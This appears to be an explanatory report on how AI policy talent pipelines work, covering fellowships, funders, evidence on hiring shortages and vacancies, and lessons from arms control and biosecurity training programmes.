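# Building a talent pipeline for AI governance and policy work

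## What an AI policy talent pipeline is and how it differs from a technical one

AI governance is the laws, rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, together with the study of them. A talent pipeline is a series of programmes that takes people from first interest in a field to a lasting job in it. An AI policy pipeline aims to bring people who understand the technology into the offices that write, enforce or advise on the rules, and to teach the people already working there. Separate organisations run the stages, so the pipeline is more a path that people take than a single scheme.

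A machine-learning engineer in the United States with four years of work experience, but none in government, might start with a course. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends one by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which takes six days full time or longer alongside a job. She could then do a short fellowship. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offers three funded months with a mentor, and each fellow on its research track produces a substantial piece of policy research.

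She could then apply for a longer policy fellowship, a paid, fixed-term post that trains someone in policy work and is usually funded from outside the host. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs one of the best known. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort, which sets out the timetable. Applicants had until the end of August 2026 to answer written questions, followed by interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach possible hosts, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The placement, during which a fellow works inside a host organisation, usually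 begins in the summer.

Our engineer would earn a base salary of $130,000 for twelve months, with a possible second term. Horizon would pay her, but her host office (a legislator's office, committee, agency or think tank) would direct her daily work. When the funding ended, she would need an ordinary job. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have found one in policy or government.

Few people need every step. Horizon does not require policy experience, so the course and the short fellowship are optional preparation. Mid-career recruits move into AI policy from an established career in another field, often after ten years or more. Horizon's 2027 call adds a senior level, paying $190,000 or more, for people with at least roughly twelve years of work experience.

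### Where the jobs are

In the US Congress, personal staff work for one member and committee staff work for a committee. New recruits to a personal office mostly do administrative work and help constituents, and often move to legislation after a year or two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*. Committee staff draft more of the bills, and tend to have already worked in a personal office or built expertise elsewhere. More junior committee staff help prepare hearings, for instance by looking for witnesses and drafting questions. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, found that committee staff often evaluate technical information and liaise with outside experts, work in which someone who knows AI can be useful early.

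Executive agencies carry out laws and presidential directives. A junior civil servant there might help manage a research programme or a defence contract. Work at a regulator is closer to enforcement, and a junior analyst helps draft rules or assembles evidence for investigations. The two American regulators that matter most for AI are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, and the Federal Trade Commission, which has investigated companies for deceptive claims about AI products. The White House hires few beginners, but state governments hire more. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* argues that one capable hire can make a large difference in a state capital because so few technical staff work there.

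Outside government, a junior researcher at a think tank gathers evidence, drafts papers and briefings, and sometimes follows a senior colleague into a new administration. Junior staff at international bodies such as the United Nations, NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepare background papers and meetings for member governments. In an AI company's policy team, a junior employee typically tracks bills and drafts the company's responses to official consultations. Company jobs can give staff influence over how a developer handles risk, though 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* warns that working at a leading developer may also help speed up AI development.

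### What separates it from a technical pipeline

Pipelines for technical AI safety researchers look broadly similar to policy ones, with courses, mentored fellowships and a job at the end. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes one stream of a research training programme built around named mentors. Tufts University's *External Opportunities* lists both the Anthropic Fellows Program, which an AI company runs to speed up safety research and develop researchers, and a policy fellowship at RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for government. Technical and policy work overlap, since some projects in the MATS stream consist of reading the literature and collecting outside opinions, which is close to what a think tank does.

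Policy and technical pipelines differ in how applicants prove their ability. A technical applicant can point to code that runs or an experiment that someone else can repeat, and a stranger with the right training can judge it. Policy research is the most similar, since prior research experience is the most important qualification for it. In other policy work, much of the proof is having worked with people the employer trusts. 80,000 Hours says that reputation and relationships in Congress often matter more than a job title, and its guide to government work describes 20 to 30 informal conversations as normal for someone entering a new part of Washington. In HVAPS (2025), a job bulletin of the House of Representatives, Congresswoman Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico sought a communications adviser with experience on Capitol Hill or in high-level political communications, and strongly preferred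 ties to the state. This is a single advertisement, and for a communications post, but it shows a barrier outsiders can face, since technical skill alone would not have met its requirements.

Formal credentials also matter, though how much depends on who is in power. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term.

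Control over hiring is also more dispersed than in technical work. Anthropic can hire the researchers it trains, but Horizon and other outside programmes cannot appoint anyone to a Senate committee. Each of the 535 members of Congress runs an office with its own habits and priorities, the majority party controls the committee chairs, and the White House picks political appointees, who lead agencies for as long as the president wants them. Civil servants enter through a separate, slow official process. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, and many require a security clearance, which is formal government permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. Getting one can take more than a year. A training programme can therefore prepare people, introduce them to potential hosts and pay for a trial period, but the host decides whether to keep them.

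Elections also disrupt policy careers more than technical ones. Technical hiring rises and falls with company revenue and research grants, but laboratories do not usually lose their staff when a party loses an election. Congressional staff almost always work for one party, and a member's defeat can end every job in the office. Roughly 4,000 political appointees across the executive branch usually leave when the presidency changes hands. A past donation to one party can shut a candidate out of posts controlled by the other. Funding is also uncertain, because a new agency office needs money that the president may request but only Congress can grant. An externally funded fellowship protects the host from that problem, but only for a year or two.

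A policy career can depend heavily on one politician. According to research cited by 80,000 Hours, lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. This is indirect evidence about current staffers, since the lobbyists were former staff, but it suggests that much of what a staffer gains is access to particular people, which can be lost when those people leave office.

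Opportunities to change policy can appear within weeks of a crisis, and people who already have the knowledge and contacts are best placed to use them. This is the main argument for training people before there are obvious jobs for them. The drawback is that nobody can predict which office or party will matter when an opportunity comes.

Finally, it is hard to tell what a policy worker contributed and whether it helped. A paper lists its authors, but a bill carries the name of its sponsor, although the late Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff did 95% of the detailed drafting and negotiation. Even if a clause can be traced to a particular adviser, its value may stay in doubt for years. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove the rise in deaths. That rise continued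 through 2022. With policy research, it is usually hard to tell whether a given report led a government to adopt a policy, or whether the policy was a good one.

Policy programmes therefore rely on what they can count, usually the retention rate, which is the share of former participants who hold a job in the field at a stated later date. This rate does not show what would have happened without the programme, including who would have held the job instead. Technical programmes have the same problem, but they can at least present their participants' research as evidence.

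### From one research group to a field

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the oldest of the specialist organisations. It began at Yale University in 2016 as one of the first academic groups to study the policy implications of AI, and published its first research agenda in 2018, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. At that stage, people could study AI policy, but there were hardly any careers in it.

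A much larger grant came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* presented it as a source of nonpartisan analysis for policymakers. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and later advised the president on technology and national security. The centre worked on export controls and data protection when few officials were thinking about AI, and its researchers were ready to testify when Congress began asking. By July 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

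Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit its staff in 2019, kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he could find very few programmes to send the technical people to. He then set up a fellowship, which Open Philanthropy incubated and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon became an independent nonprofit the same year.

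Horizon expanded between 2023 and 2026. Founders Pledge's undated recommendation to donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counted more than 50 fellows placed, and the 2026 call mentions over 100 fellows and alumni. In April 2025 Horizon added a part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 a person. Horizon's job advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, gives a target of 100 to 150 participants a year.

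GovAI also expanded its work in Washington over the same period. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced plans for a larger presence there and for programmes that lead to careers beyond research and policy. GovAI held a Washington fellowship from June to August 2026, and in September began a twelve-week part-time programme for people already working in government and think tanks. Older institutions now run AI policy fellowships too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a new group of fellows in October.

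### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind CSET and Horizon, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It started as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz are still its main funders. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, they have given away more than $5 billion, but that total covers causes as varied as malaria, housing and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't show how much AI policy training receives. Grants in Coefficient Giving's recent AI governance call typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year and could fund training and mentorship, according to *Request for Proposals*.

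That call aimed to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Concern about this risk is common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Its donors fund much AI policy training. Coefficient Giving chooses causes in a similar way, by considering how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. It also supports effective altruist groups directly.

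Horizon's other donors have included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon needed a wide range of donors to last. Still, Coefficient Giving funds much of the field, and 80,000 Hours, which publishes some of the career advice about it, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The 80,000 Hours guides are informative about how offices work, but the organisation wants more people to take these jobs. Press critics have also questioned the placements themselves, as in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions and refuses money meant to influence specific policy outcomes.

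## Finding out which people are in short supply

Anyone designing a training programme in AI policy has to find out which people employers cannot hire. They can ask hiring managers, count advertised vacancies, compare applications with places, or look at who already works in government. An employer may report a shortage because no qualified person applied, because qualified people turned down the salary, or because it never had the money for a post. Training more people helps mainly in the first case.

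### Asking employers

The largest recent survey is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from September 2025. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 leaders of organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. They asked whom the leaders planned to hire, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. One to three years of policy experience was plenty, and could include legal work or contributing to public consultations. Barnes did not report how many leaders gave each answer, so readers can't tell which shortages were mentioned most often.

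BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers most wanted people who could lead work without close supervision and who cared about the risks of AI. BlueDot describes the ideal policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government, knows whom to approach, and has turned technical research into clear memos. This description combines several employers' wishes, so perhaps no single employer requires everything in it.

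John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He called the resulting report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. In the few on governance, interviewees described a shortage of people with both policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government, and rated time in a congressional office, agency or think tank far above a policy project done in isolation.

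*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, spring 2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Zurek found "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations need, and the fullest public account dated from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggested a need for people with both technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators. That fits what MATS heard, but confirms it only weakly because Zurek relied heavily on MATS's own publications. Zurek had also been in the field for only four months, and was less sure of the governance findings than of any others.

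Surveys like these are cheap to run and help show what employers value. They are worse at measuring how many people are missing, because a manager can describe an ideal recruit without having the money to hire one. The organisations running them also have a stake in the answers. BlueDot ends its account by recommending its own free 30-hour course, MATS trains researchers, and 80,000 Hours runs a job board. Most respondents lead organisations concerned with AI risk, so their answers may not reflect what other employers want. When hiring staff, a member of Congress might care more about party loyalty or ties to the home state than about anything the respondents listed.

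Surveys also go out of date while people train. Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will usually start a placement in the summer of 2027, almost two years after the 80,000 Hours survey. MATS published an earlier report on hiring needs in 2024 and has not formally checked how accurate it turned out to be.

### Counting vacancies

An advertised vacancy is stronger evidence of need than a stated wish to hire, because the employer has usually found the money. *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examined three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. For leadership posts, employers most often asked for management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills. Research and technical skills mattered much less for those posts, although most of the field's fellowships teach research.

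Trends on that board are hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that staff list only jobs they think could help reduce the largest risks from AI, and that they have become better at finding such jobs. A rise in policy listings could therefore reflect more jobs or more thorough searching.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) takes advertisements directly from employers' hiring systems, so its sample doesn't depend on the editors' choices. On 17 June 2026 it counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6%, or roughly four posts, were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. The sample is small, is not specific to policy, and leaves out jobs that employers fill through personal contacts.

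A one-day count also exaggerates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. A post that stays open for eight months is eight times as likely to appear in it as one that closes after a month. If senior posts take longer to fill, they make up less than 46% of hiring.

### 18,000 applications for 81 places

The ratio of applicants to places seems to contradict the employers. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 people into its three-month research fellowships, or one for every 222 applications. (The director's introduction to the same annual report gives 74 participants, or one for every 243.) Places had grown faster than applications since the year before. GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024, and its reported 125% rise in fellows implies about 36 places that year, or one for every 269 applications.

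Fellowships can attract many applicants while jobs go unfilled, because the 18,000 applications came from people who wanted training, and employers were looking for people who could already do a particular job. This doesn't explain why so few of the many interested people become the candidates employers want.

Double counting accounts for some of it. GovAI took in three cohorts in 2025, so one person could have applied three times. If everyone had, there would have been 6,000 people, or 74 for each place. Many also apply to several programmes at once, so adding up applications across programmes would count them more than once. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant advised others to polish their MATS application, since most fellowships ask similar questions and they could largely paste their answers from one form to the next.

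AI has made applying easier still. Recruiters in AI safety report a growing number of AI-written applications, some from people who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. But weak applications cannot explain the whole surplus. If GovAI rejected 95% of its 18,000 applications as unserious, 900 would remain, or 11 for each place. Even if each remaining applicant had applied three times, there would be 300 people for 81 places.

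The volume of applications may do more harm by making good candidates harder to spot. Reading 18,000 applications at five minutes each would take one person 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks. Zurek identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and at least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek suggests that too few applicants met the basic requirements, but hurried screening could also leave places unfilled.

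A lack of experienced people explains more of the paradox. Interviewees told MATS that each senior researcher in a technical organisation can properly supervise only a few juniors, so managers hire people who need little supervision. Some also said three-month fellowship projects were too short to show who could work independently. BlueDot's hiring managers also wanted people who could work independently, and the June vacancy count gives some support to this explanation.

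For policy jobs, though, candidates need not have many years of the missing experience. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey would accept one to three years, and MATS's interviewees stressed time in government over seniority. On that evidence, someone who has spent two years in a congressional office and then studied AI may be easier to place than a researcher finishing a third fellowship. This is also a reason to pay for more government placements before more research places. Senior recruits from other professions have their own reasons for moving or staying put.

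Location and nationality narrow the choice further. Work on American policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and work on European policy often requires living in Brussels. A worldwide total of 18,000 could include very few people eligible for a given job, which may be why employers have trouble finding European citizens who know AI.

Employers also lack organisers and communicators. GovAI wrote of the field's "urgent demand for non-research focused talent" and added an Applied Track to its London fellowship in summer 2026. The track was for people with experience in areas such as communications, advocacy, events, operations or fundraising, who would spend three months on a project other than traditional research. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes plenty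 of people eager to do technical research and fewer who are good at outreach or organising.

Zurek heard that many openings for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. This is anecdotal, but it fits the training available. Zurek expected technical fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 and found few programmes for generalists. Fellowships also tend to select for research ability, so they help researchers enter the field but may reject capable organisers.

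The remaining explanation is that there are too few funded jobs. Some of the larger organisations in MATS's interviews had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more staff. BlueDot's hiring managers worked for organisations of fewer than 50 people that could not match the salaries of large technology companies. Better pay might fill some of those posts faster than another course would. People also seem to be queuing for jobs. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* mentions people who move from one fellowship to the next instead of taking a job. One reader replied that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for a post can take the best and leave similarly capable people to drift into other fields.

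A lack of funding cannot fully explain the shortage, because paid posts stay open and some fellowships leave places empty. The evidence for a shortage of people with government experience and organising skill is stronger, because employers describe it in several separate exercises, though many of those employers belong to the same small community. A better measure than GovAI's ratio would be the number of qualified applicants per vacancy, together with how long each post stayed open and how many people turned it down over pay.

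### AI specialists in Congress

Looking at who already works in government can reveal gaps that are never advertised as vacancies. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, an October article for the news site Transformer, that none of the 435 members of the House of Representatives appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the exception by hiring an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

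Moran had introduced a bill in June that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He told Irwin that every other office has somebody who handles AI when it comes up, along with other subjects. His new fellow would work alongside the staffer who already covers legislation, and he wanted someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Even this job may be a little broader than AI, since Moran's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a paid post supporting his work on emerging technology and national security.

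The finding depends on who is counted. Irwin's count covered people whom House members employ directly, which excludes committee staff and can exclude fellows paid by an outside body such as TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people, five of them in the personal offices of House members. Not all five specialise in AI, but one had helped revise AI legislation in New York State and another had worked on AI infrastructure. Liang's *Meet the January 2024 Fellows* describes a TechCongress fellow who joined Representative Don Beyer's office to work on AI in areas such as cybersecurity, employment and data privacy.

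Job titles can hide expertise too. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff. One of them, Connor Sandagata, advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and other technology issues. A count of people who work only on AI would leave him out, though he may know as much about it as a specialist.

It is also unclear how many specialists Congress needs. Members' offices get much of their technical knowledge from committee staff, who prepare briefings that personal staff then adapt to the member's priorities. An office that can call on a good committee might reasonably assign AI to a generalist. Representative Moran has less of that help. He does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, and the select committee on China, where he does sit, has technology staff but cannot send a bill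 to the House floor. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so members in the minority have fewer experts to ask. Congress no longer has its own technology office either. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026) dates that office from 1974 to 1995, and *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported in November that a bipartisan bill would revive it.

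An office may have no AI specialists because nobody suitable applied or because it never advertised. The second explanation fits the House better, since Irwin found no other member recruiting directly for a post devoted to AI. Training more candidates would not by itself create these posts. An outside body can fund them temporarily by paying fellows' salaries, and members can fund them in the longer term from their own office budgets, as others may do if Moran's fellow proves useful.

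## What arms control and biosecurity did to build policy expertise

Arms control and biosecurity both had to train people for government before many offices were seeking them. Arms control limits weapons by agreement between rival states. Biosecurity guards against dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Foundations paid for much of the arms control training from the 1960s, and the US Defense Department helped start a leading biosecurity fellowship in 2012. Both fields are old enough to show where some of their trainees went, and arms control also shows what happens when a large funder leaves.

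### How arms control trained its experts

Academics developed most of the theory of arms control at the start of the Kennedy administration, according to Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. Many of them belonged to two overlapping circles. One was at RAND, which began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces and attracted strategists such as Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter. The other was a study group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with money from the Ford Foundation. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling, who moved between RAND and university posts, published *Strategy and Arms Control* with Morton Halperin. They argued that two hostile powers could still agree on steps that made nuclear war less likely. From 1963 Ford also funded a committee under the Harvard chemist Paul Doty that studied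 disarmament jointly with Soviet scientists, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*.

By the early 1970s Doty and McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation, were worried that the experts of the Second World War generation were leaving with nobody to replace them. Bundy, a former Harvard dean and national security adviser to President Kennedy, pushed new grants through without the foundation's usual procedures. In 1973 Ford set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard got $3 million, Cornell got $400,000 over five years, and MIT and a graduate institute in Geneva also got grants. The Harvard programme funded 11 fellows in its first year, and more than 400 passed through over the next 25 years. Ford later gave another $4 million to make the programme a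 permanent research centre, now the Belfer Center, as The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School* reported.

About 35% of the centre's fellows went on to work in Washington, some on congressional staffs and others in departments such as Defense. That figure comes from *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, an article that Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, wrote for the student newspaper during Ronald Reagan's presidency. The Belfer Center's *1980-1981 Annual Report* counted more than 75 research fellows and graduate students since 1973, so the Washington group was probably about 25 people by then. Some people at the centre rose quickly. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor, had co-written a study of nuclear power that the Carter administration adopted, and he joined Carter's State Department. Others lost their chance when the presidency changed hands. Carter nominated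 Albert Carnesale, a former associate director of the centre, to chair the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1980, but Reagan won the election and Carnesale never served. Doty told Blinken that arms control specialists had had little to do in Washington for most of Reagan's time in office.

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation entered the field in the mid-1980s and soon became one of its largest funders. Ruth Adams, who ran its peace and security programme for seven years, helped give $133 million to 655 recipients. The first round of grants included $300,000 for graduate research at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*. From 2002 MacArthur tried to create lasting university posts for scientists who worked on security policy. Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds into Science Policy Positions* lists awards of $700,000 to $1.35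 million to universities including Princeton, Cornell and Georgia Tech. MacArthur would pay for each new post at first, and the university would then take over the funding. Cornell created a new post, but many of the other universities spent the money on existing ones, so a count of MacArthur-funded posts would overstate how many scientists the grants added to the field.

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship took a cheaper and more practical approach. It pays fellows a salary to work for up to nine months at an organisation in Washington, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), a foundation that helped start it in 1987. Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Impact* counts 222 fellowships, or fewer than six a year. Even at the top of the programme's listed budget range, $500,000 a year, that is less than $90,000 a fellow. At least 129 fellows went on to earn a graduate degree, and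 Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Post Fellowship Careers* includes a senior official at the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The careers page lists only selected fellows, so it doesn't show what a typical fellow goes on to do. The Stanton Foundation later paid for research posts in nuclear security at several universities and think tanks, an approach closer to the Harvard model.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

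Eighteen years after Ford's first grant, the Harvard centre helped shape the Nunn-Lugar Act, a major disarmament law. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) gathers participants' accounts of how that happened.

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev, and the country began to break up with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, went to Moscow and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the arsenal while the plotters held him captive. Gorbachev did not answer. Nunn told Russia Matters that he and his staff worked out the idea for a bill on the plane home. He and Representative Les Aspin then proposed spending defence money on securing Soviet weapons and on humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support and opponents attacked the plan as foreign aid, so Nunn and Aspin withdrew it.

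Ashton Carter, who directed the Harvard centre, had just led a study, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, of how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could fail. On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Carter stayed afterwards with three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, to draft a new bill. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. The same day, senators from both parties publicly asked for up to $500 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. The Senate approved the measure on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

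By Lugar's count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by December 2009. Carter went on to oversee it as an assistant secretary of defense. William Perry, a Stanford researcher who had also attended the November meeting, became secretary of defense, and Carter took the same post much later.

Soskis thinks that Nunn might have passed a bill like this without the researchers' study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because Congress was about to go home for the year and the Soviet Union had only weeks left. Several senators who had opposed the earlier plan voted for the new one, and Nunn said that Carter's report "had an astounding effect", in remarks that the Clinton White House published. But other things had changed too. Lugar had joined, which gave the bill a Republican sponsor. He and Nunn presented it as a defence measure,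 whereas the earlier plan had looked like aid. A Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, had come to Washington and asked senators directly for help. Nunn's and Lugar's aides were also working on a similar scheme before they heard Carter speak.

In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), the grantmaker Carl Robichaud credited the non-governmental sector with starting the programme. Nunn's memory of the flight home suggests that it began with him. The accounts fit together best if Nunn supplied the aim and the researchers supplied detail and evidence that won over his colleagues.

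Personal contact was just as important. Carter and Perry had been meeting Nunn and Lugar for years at events that Carnegie paid for. One former member of the Harvard team said in an interview that without the study Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill, that the researchers could not have made law without the senators, and that the two sides might not have connected without those earlier relationships. Three Senate aides also knew the subject well enough to start drafting with a specialist the day they met him. A pipeline that produced only professors would not have supplied those aides.

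### Adler's argument and its critics

The interview comes from a doctoral thesis by Sara Kutchesfahani, who explained Nunn-Lugar as the work of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of how a problem works and use it to advise governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, had already applied the idea to arms control as a whole. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start or how to limit it. Adler argued they relied instead on the theories and models of American experts. Politicians adopted some of these ideas and kept them. The ideas then spread to other governments, until Washington and Moscow had a shared understanding of what arms control was for.

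Adler described the experts as several factions that disagreed with one another but had enough common ground to oppose the same rivals. Their influence also depended on politicians, who decided which ideas to adopt.

Structural realists, who explain world politics mainly by the balance of power between states, could reply that the United States and the Soviet Union would have signed agreements when it suited them, and that the experts only supplied the vocabulary. Nunn-Lugar gives this view some support, since Nunn was already looking for a policy when he met Carter, but the timing fits less well. The Soviet collapse threatened American interests as much in early November, when Congress would not pay, as it did two weeks later, when the Senate voted for the money by a huge margin.

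It can also be hard to say which experts mattered. Kutchesfahani credited the Soviet visitors with turning the debate from humanitarian aid to national security. Soskis was not convinced, because American researchers had been making the security argument too. Doty and his deputy Michael Nacht admitted to Blinken that links between a university centre and a particular policy were often hard to identify.

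Experts can also gain influence without producing good policy. American and Soviet negotiators signed several agreements in the 1970s while both countries kept building thousands of weapons, and critics have said that arms control managed the arms race when it should have ended it. Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race, complained to Blinken that some research centres tried too hard to find "creative uses for nuclear weapons". He thought a centre was most useful as a serious critic that did not share the government's assumptions. That advice is difficult to follow for a training programme that needs government offices to hire its graduates.

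### Biosecurity before and after COVID-19

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, serves people who have usually already started a career. According to the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), as the centre was then called, it founded the fellowship in 2012 with support from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. That Pentagon agency also runs the Nunn-Lugar programme.

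Applicants to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship need a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral course or at least three years of relevant experience, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The fellowship is part time and consists of three multi-day workshops, with other chances to meet senior people in the field. The centre reported choosing 30 fellows from 228 applicants in *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2022). It chose 30 from about 350 for the class of 2024, the largest pool in the fellowship's history. For the class of 2026 it chose 25 from more than 270, or about 11 applicants per place, compared with 222 for GovAI in 2025. The entry rules probably discourage casual applicants, and a small staff can read 270 applications properly.

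By the end of 2023 the fellowship had more than 300 alumni in government, industry and universities. Many fellows already had good jobs in the field when they joined. The 2024 class, for example, included someone from the Homeland Security office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Later promotions are therefore weak evidence of what the workshops added.

Application numbers are also a poor guide to how demand for biosecurity experts changed with the pandemic, because they measure interest in the field, not jobs, and because the centre opened the fellowship to nearly all countries in 2022. The pool grew by about half between the classes of 2022 and 2024, then shrank by roughly a quarter by 2026. Changes at the White House are more direct evidence of demand, at least for a handful of senior posts. President Trump's National Security Council folded its global health security team into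 another office in 2018, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Government interest therefore fell shortly before the pandemic and recovered only after it began. By then the Johns Hopkins fellowship had several classes of alumni, because the centre had trained people without waiting for jobs to appear.

### When the largest funder left

According to Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work in the late 2010s, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Nearly a third of the field's private money therefore depended on one foundation's strategy.

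Starting in 2015, the MacArthur Foundation put roughly $100 million into a "big bet" on reducing nuclear risk. It wanted a stronger international system for controlling nuclear weapons by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation hired outside evaluators, who reported their findings in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020). According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, they concluded that the grants had helped to keep diplomatic channels open, but that neither the grants nor world events offered a "line-of-sight" to the goals. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field.

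The MacArthur Foundation phased out its nuclear funding. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* records 52 closing grants worth about $30 million, and a more diverse supply of new talent was one of their four aims. Its *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation* describes a $1 million endowment that will permanently fund a nuclear policy fellow every two years. In 2022, MacArthur gave the Scoville fellowship $200,000 for two and a half years, or about $80,000 a year, which is a large sum for such a small programme to replace.

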